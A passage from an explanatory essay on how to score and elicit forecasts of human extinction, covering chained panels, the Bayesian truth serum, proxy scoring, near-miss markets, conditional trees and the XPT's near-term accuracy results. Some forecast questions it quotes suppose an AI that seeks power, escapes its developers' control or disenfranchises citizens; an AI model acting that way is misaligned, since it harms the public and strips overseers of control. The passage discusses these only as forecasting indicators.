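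Short delays nearly remove the problem from a single link, but not from a chain. The 8.2% figure depends on the 2031 panel being honest for some reason other than its scores. If its members care only about their scores, they will leave out the risk between 2031 and 2036, and the next panel will leave out the risk after that. The last panel is scored on an outcome that can only be "no", so its best report is zero. The panel before it should therefore predict zero, and so should every earlier panel, including today's. Monthly links would give the same result in more steps.

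A chain therefore needs at least one panel that reports honestly without being rewarded for it, and the best place for it is near the beginning. The chain could still help compare forecasters. If two people agree about the next five years but disagree about the rest of the century, the panel in 2031 may have learned something about which of them was closer.

### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec's "Bayesian truth serum" (2004) is designed to reward honest answers without assuming that the majority is right. Respondents choose an answer and also predict how many others will choose each answer. They are rewarded for accurate predictions and for choosing answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. Suppose 30% of forecasters say that the extinction risk is above 1%, when the group had predicted 20%. Each of them gets ln(0.30/0.20), or about +0.41, for that answer.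 Those who chose "1% or less" get ln(0.70/0.80), or about −0.13, although they are in the majority. The method assumes that people treat their own opinion as evidence that others hold it too, so they expect it to be more common than the rest of the group predicts. Like the self-resolving market, it requires a common prior. It also requires a fairly large group that chooses among fixed categories. Even then, the scores can make little sense. Zhou and colleagues (2019) used the method to score experts on energy prices. According to Lehmann, it gave high scores for predicting that the price of oil in Australia would rise by 11% to 25%, or by more than 50%, but a negative score for anything in between.

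### What the experiments have tested

Lehmann describes the evidence for the methods in his review as "sparse and weak", and he doesn't yet recommend any of them for use in science, policy or business. Most of the methods are too complicated for researchers to explain to participants, and an incentive can't affect what people do if they don't understand it.

In most studies of the truth serum, researchers simply told participants that honest answers would earn the most. Lehmann calls this "the intimidation method", and it works fairly well. Weaver and Prelec (2013) asked people what share of their earnings they would donate. People who faced no consequences said 77%. Those told that honesty would pay said 47%, close to the 44% that people gave when the donations were real.

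An organiser could make the same promise about extinction forecasts, and Metaculus's general advice to its users already comes close to it. But the promise may be false, because under all of these methods honesty is the best strategy only if other people are honest too and other assumptions hold. Lehmann worries that participants will stop trusting researchers if they discover this, and some Metaculus users already joke about it.

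Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2025) found a more encouraging result in a study that fully explained the rewards to participants. People guessed which of two boxes the researchers had selected, and could draw marbles from that box to get more evidence. Each draw required a tedious, unpaid task. People betting on the right answer did the most tasks, followed by those betting on other people's answers, then those paid a flat fee. The extra evidence made guesses more accurate. This suggests that rewards for matching other people's answers can get people to do research they would otherwise skip, which is useful on extinction questions even if the rewards don't make people more honest.

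The most relevant study for small probabilities is *Improving Low-Probability Judgments*, by Atanasov and colleagues (2025). Lehmann reports that they tested proxy scoring, in which the organiser scores each forecast against a combination of other people's forecasts, such as the average. It made forecasts of unlikely events significantly more accurate than forecasts made without a reward, and worked about as well as the Brier score. This is good evidence that proxy scores can improve low-probability forecasts in general, but it doesn't show whether they would do so for extinction, where people share much less evidence and have more reason to suspect one another of understating the probability.

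Proxy scores may also help identify good forecasters before their questions resolve. In two past tournaments, Atanasov, Karger and Tetlock (2023) combined ordinary scores on resolved questions with proxy scores on the rest. The combined scores predicted forecasters' eventual accuracy better than their past results alone, especially when few questions had resolved. The proxy scores were very informative in one tournament and barely informative in the other, and Lehmann could not find an explanation for the difference.

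The forecasters in those tournaments expected the organisers to score them against real outcomes, so they had a reason to be honest apart from proxy scores. Lehmann thinks such data can't show how people would behave if they were rewarded only for matching others. He would prefer randomised trials that compare each method with simply asking people what they believe, which he says usually works well.

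## Using questions that do resolve

Instead of asking about extinction, an organiser can ask about alarming events that would leave forecasters alive to be scored, such as a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity, a war between nuclear powers that ends in a ceasefire, or an AI system that its developers have to destroy because they can't control it. A forecaster does best by answering these questions honestly, and she can learn from the results. However, it is difficult to derive a probability of extinction from her answers.

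### Catastrophes with survivors

The closest substitute for a question about existential catastrophe is one about a smaller catastrophe. Metaculus has asked since 2018 whether the world's population will fall by a tenth. In 2026, for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people, both from any source and from AI in particular. The panel also estimated the chance of a smaller disaster involving AI.

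Sudden extinction would also kill at least a tenth of humanity, so an honest probability of losing at least a tenth is an upper bound on the probability of sudden extinction. This bound can be too high to be much use. In November 2025, the Metaculus forecasts were 35% for losing at least a tenth of humanity and 1% for extinction.

A question about whether a catastrophe will kill at least a tenth of humanity would also resolve yes if everyone died, but nobody would then be left to award a score. Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance of such a catastrophe is 10%, and would value her points as usual if she survived it. Her best report leaves out the futures in which everyone dies, so it is below 10% if she gives extinction any chance.

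| Share of these catastrophes that kill everyone | Her probability of extinction | Her best report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.1% | 9.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 1% | 9.1% |
| 1 in 2 | 5% | 5.3% |
| 9 in 10 | 9% | 1.1% |

The substitute therefore works well for people who expect most catastrophes to stop short of extinction. But someone who thinks a hostile AI would kill either everyone or no one still has nearly as much reason to report too low a probability as she would without it.

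Dangers can also rank differently for smaller catastrophes than for extinction. The superforecasters in the XPT thought nuclear weapons more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe this century, but AI more likely to cause extinction. Dividing their median extinction forecasts by their median catastrophe forecasts suggests that they thought roughly one in six AI catastrophes would kill everybody, compared with about one in fifty nuclear catastrophes. A government that set its priorities using only the catastrophe forecasts would worry more about nuclear weapons, which these forecasters considered less likely than AI to end humanity.

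### Markets in near misses

In *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses*, Stuart Armstrong proposed using questions further removed from extinction, about disasters that almost happened. Futarchy is Robin Hanson's idea of letting prediction markets guide government policy. Armstrong is more worried that people are irrational about existential risks, and that markets do little to correct this, than that nobody could collect after a catastrophe. Many existential catastrophes would leave survivors or take time to kill everyone, and Hanson's refuge tickets might pay out in some of them.

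Traders who greatly overestimate a risk lose a little money every year until they change their minds or run out, while traders who underestimate it lose nothing until the disaster happens. Suppose a yes share in a yearly disaster market costs 1 cent when the true chance is 3%. Someone who bets against the disaster every year would lose 2 cents a year on average, but she has a 40% chance of making money thirty years in a row. If the disaster is extinction, any surviving trader who bet against it every year has made money every year. Armstrong finds a bias toward underestimating the risk in all markets on rare disasters, and for extinction the bias is complete because bets on it never pay out.

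Armstrong suggests betting on large meteors that pass between the Earth and the Moon, conventional wars that involve nuclear powers, and the rates of nuclear and biotech accidents. People survive these events, and they happen repeatedly, so both optimists and pessimists would lose money when they are wrong.

The method works best for meteors, because geometry gives the ratio of near misses to impacts. The Moon is about 60 Earth radii away, so a disc reaching out to the Moon has about 3,600 times the area of the Earth's own disc. If we ignore the extra objects that gravity pulls in, about one in 3,600 meteors that cross the larger disc hits the Earth. If traders expect two rocks of a certain size to pass within the Moon's distance each century, their forecast implies an impact roughly every 180,000 years.

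No such ratio exists for wars. Two analysts might both expect three conventional wars between nuclear powers in the next century, but one might think each war has a 1 in 10 chance of ending in an all-out nuclear exchange, and the other 1 in 1,000. Their estimates of the chance of at least one such exchange over the century would be 27% and 0.3%, yet they would earn the same in a market on the number of wars. If all three wars stayed conventional, the evidence would favour the lower estimate by only about 1.4 to 1.

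Accidents are harder still to interpret. When an officer recognises a false missile alarm in time, one person concludes that the world was lucky and another that the safeguards worked. A laboratory that starts reporting its accidents properly will appear to have become more dangerous. Near-miss markets would also bring back a problem that extinction markets avoid, because a trader could cause a biotech accident, survive it and collect the winnings.

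### Conditional trees

An organiser can also ask forecasters how a near miss would change their forecasts. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Conditional Trees* for the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, defining extinction as a population below 5,000. A conditional tree starts from an event that may happen soon, branches according to whether it happens, and ends with the probability of the outcome of interest.

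The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. They asked each person for a probability of extinction, then for events that were at least 10% likely and would substantially change that probability. A question-writing team turned the answers into 75 questions with precise rules. One is whether, by 2030, AI systems will do any of several things to a country's people, such as freezing the assets of at least 1% of them for over a year or keeping at least 5% of voting-age citizens out of a national election. Another is whether, by 2050, developers will have to disable or destroy an AI worth more than $5 million because it has started seeking power.

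Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely the events were and how far each would move their probability of extinction. McCaslin and colleagues used these answers to calculate what share of a forecaster's uncertainty about extinction each question could be expected to remove. The highest-scoring question, at 6.3%, was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and be met with an ineffectual response. The question about frozen assets and elections came second, at 3.6%. The researchers compared these with the ten most popular suitable AI questions from two forecasting platforms, the best of which scored 0.28%. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times more informative than those from the platforms (p = 0.025).

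The exact figures mean little because there were only eight forecasters, and some of their answers took a minute or less. The broad result is believable, since people choose popular questions because they find them interesting, not for what they reveal about extinction. Even the best question left about 94% of the uncertainty in place. It was also about a survivable catastrophe, so a great many people might die before it resolved.

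### The terms that nobody scores

The arithmetic behind a tree with one indicator is

P(extinction) = P(indicator) × P(extinction | indicator) + P(no indicator) × P(extinction | no indicator).

Suppose a worried forecaster and a sceptic both give a 20% chance to some warning sign by the end of 2030. The worried forecaster puts the chance of extinction at 10% if the sign appears and 1% if it doesn't, which gives 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1% = 2.8% overall. The sceptic thinks extinction is ten times less likely in either case.

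| | Worried forecaster | Sceptic | When a score arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator by 2030 | 20% | 20% | 2031, for a yes or a no |
| Extinction, if the indicator appears | 10% | 1% | 2101, for a no only |
| Extinction, if it doesn't | 1% | 0.1% | 2101, for a no only |
| Extinction overall | 2.8% | 0.28% | 2101, for a no only |

In 2031 the two forecasters receive identical scores whether or not the warning sign appeared. Their probabilities of extinction are now 10% and 1% if it did, or 1% and 0.1% if it didn't. They still disagree by a factor of ten, and their scores are no reason to prefer either forecaster. Their whole disagreement is about the probability of extinction with and without the warning sign. Both are still extinction questions, so a forecaster who cares only about points should still answer zero to both.

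The tree would be more useful if they disagreed about the warning sign. Suppose they both accept the worried forecaster's conditional probabilities, but one gives the sign a 40% chance and the other 5%. Their estimates of extinction are then 4.6% and 1.45%. In 2031 both will give the same estimate, either 10% or 1%. Conditional trees can settle disagreements about what will happen in the next few years, but not about what those events would imply for extinction. The XPT's participants seem to have had both kinds of disagreement, since the superforecasters raised their estimates when they assumed very advanced AI by 2070 but stayed well below the experts' estimates.

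Longer trees help a little. Suppose a sign in 2030 would make a second sign more likely by 2050. If the first sign appears, forecasters can later get a score for the link between the two. Only the last link, from the final sign to extinction, can't be scored. An organiser can shorten that link by choosing a final sign closer to extinction, but fewer forecasters will be left to score if that sign appears.

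McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking from 2030 whether people change their forecasts as they said they would. The worried forecaster said she would raise hers to 10% if she sees the sign and lower it to 1% if she doesn't. If the sign hasn't appeared by 2031 and she still says 2.8%, then either she has learned something else or her conditional forecasts weren't what she believed. This would be a useful check on her consistency, but she could update exactly as she said and still be wrong by a factor of ten. In August 2024 Metaculus opened ten of the questions to the public under the title *Conditional Trees* (2024), with an end date of July 2100.

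Forecasters who are good at ordinary questions may not be good at conditional ones. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI forecasting systems now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but when the institute tested such systems on conditional questions about a year earlier, they did significantly worse. Its researchers are now studying the problem with Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations. They can reload a saved game, change one thing and play it again many times, so they can see what happens both with and without the change. In principle they could ask whether a civilisation will be destroyed and score the forecasters afterwards, although a game is a poor guide to how often real civilisations are destroyed.

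### Thirty-eight answers from the XPT

If forecasts of existential catastrophe can't be scored, people who do well on questions that resolve may deserve more trust when they make such forecasts. The organisers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) hoped to test this. Karger and colleagues had argued for a new kind of tournament that would hold people accountable for short-term accuracy while they debated long-term risks.

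The first results appeared in September 2025, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, on bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The total of 172 presumably includes a separate entry for each date a question asked about. The institute compared superforecasters with experts answering questions in their own fields, a sample of the educated public, and two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend.

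Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the institute reports that the best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly equivalent to ranking third from the bottom in a class of a hundred.

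Individual participants failed to beat either algorithm. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which may have been enough to beat "no change" but not to beat the trend. The institute attributes the algorithms' success partly to the questions, many of which were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

AI was the main exception. The table shows the probabilities each group had given to the actual results on three tests of language models (in mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension) and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

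| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. How far this should change anyone's estimate of extinction risk depends on how independent the four results are. If they are independent, the four ratios multiply to about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But the same advances in AI presumably led to all four, and if they count as a single surprise, the averages favour the experts by only 2.5 to 1. Someone who gave equal weight to the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction from AI and the AI experts' 3% would start at 1.7%. The smaller ratio would raise that to about 2.3%, and the larger one to almost 3%.

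Even the smaller adjustment assumes that the group that was less wrong about test scores is also less wrong about extinction. The climate questions give reason to doubt this. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, whereas superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air collected 0.01 million tonnes, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts had expected more change than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, but their forecasts were more accurate only in AI. This looks more like a general tendency among specialists to expect a lot from their own subject than special insight into AI.

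### Were the accurate forecasters more worried?

The institute also compared participants' short-range accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants did not give consistently higher or lower estimates than the rest, so the result gives no extra support to the lower estimates of the participants with the best reciprocal scores.

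This result doesn't prove that skill is irrelevant either. With 169 participants, chance alone could produce a correlation of up to about 0.15 in either direction. With only 38 questions, many about unlikely events, the scores are also a crude measure of skill. If only a quarter of the variation in scores came from lasting differences in ability, a true correlation of 0.25 would show up as about 0.12, which the institute could easily have missed.

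### What the 2026 panel expected

The surprises about AI have continued since the XPT, though less uniformly. In late 2025, the institute's expert panel forecast the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems. The median forecast was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, a new OpenAI model scored 33%, as the institute reports in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*.

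A note below the post makes this sound less dramatic. The test had only 15 problems. When the panel made its forecasts, each of the four leading models had solved just one, and together they had solved three different problems. The new model solved five, including two that none of the four had solved.

AI performance nearly reached the panel's next comparable forecast before the survey closed. In April and May 2026, panellists predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

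The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) also shows people changing their minds. In mid-2025 the panel rated the impact they expected AI to have by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Nine months later, experts who answered both times had raised their rating from 7.86 to 8.06, and superforecasters from 7.50 to 7.89. This brought the superforecasters close to the experts' rating, and on some questions they now expected faster progress than the experts did. For example, they expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the experts expected. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

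These revisions suggest that superforecasters respond to evidence. The revisions are much weaker evidence about extinction, since a person can come to expect powerful AI sooner without thinking it any more likely to kill everyone.

Other forecasts of AI have done rather well, so forecasters don't always underestimate it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast was about right on two benchmarks and fairly close on two more. It was 20 percentage points too low on a fifth, a test of hacking skills, partly because some respondents hadn't extrapolated the existing trend.

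### A different skill?

One reason to trust short-range records is that the alternatives are worse. Without them, readers have to choose between forecasters by their credentials, their confidence or how well they write. The XPT's participants beat the educated public by a wide margin, which suggests that something they did, perhaps looking up the numbers or avoiding careless answers, improved their forecasts. It seems reasonable to expect some of that care to carry over to questions about 2100.

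The case against using these questions is that ordinary tournaments reward forecasters for relying on the historical record. Astral Codex Ten describes the usual winning strategy as finding out how often something has happened in the past and then adjusting slightly for the present. Forecasters who instead reason from first principles and big ideas usually lose. AI may be an exception, because the big idea that models improve predictably as developers make them larger did better than the historical record. The record contains no human extinctions, so forecasters who have learned to rely on it will tend to give extinction a low probability whether or not the danger is real.

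Some of the experts Astral Codex Ten consulted don't think forecasters' underestimates of AI progress show that anything has gone wrong. Forecasters who say 95% should be wrong one time in twenty, and because different AI abilities tend to improve together, several years of underestimates may count as a single unlucky miss. On that view, the next error is as likely to be an overestimate as an underestimate.

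Track records seem more useful for ruling people out than for choosing among the rest. The public's poor scores are a reason to give less weight to the 5% chance of extinction that a sample of college graduates reported to the institute. But track records don't help a reader choose between 0.38% and 3%, because the two groups that gave those estimates were about equally accurate.

More resolved questions would help. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review written mostly by language models under human direction, lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses and recommends support for tournaments on intermediate milestones. It also notes that AI benchmarks often stop being informative within two years, so a question written today may resolve on a test that every model passes. Even people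 with the same training, organisation and data reach very different conclusions about AI risk, which suggests that some of the disagreement would remain however many milestone questions resolved.

The next large group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes would favour the experts by nine to one, while a no would favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1, so it would take about 25 such independent noes to outweigh a single yes.
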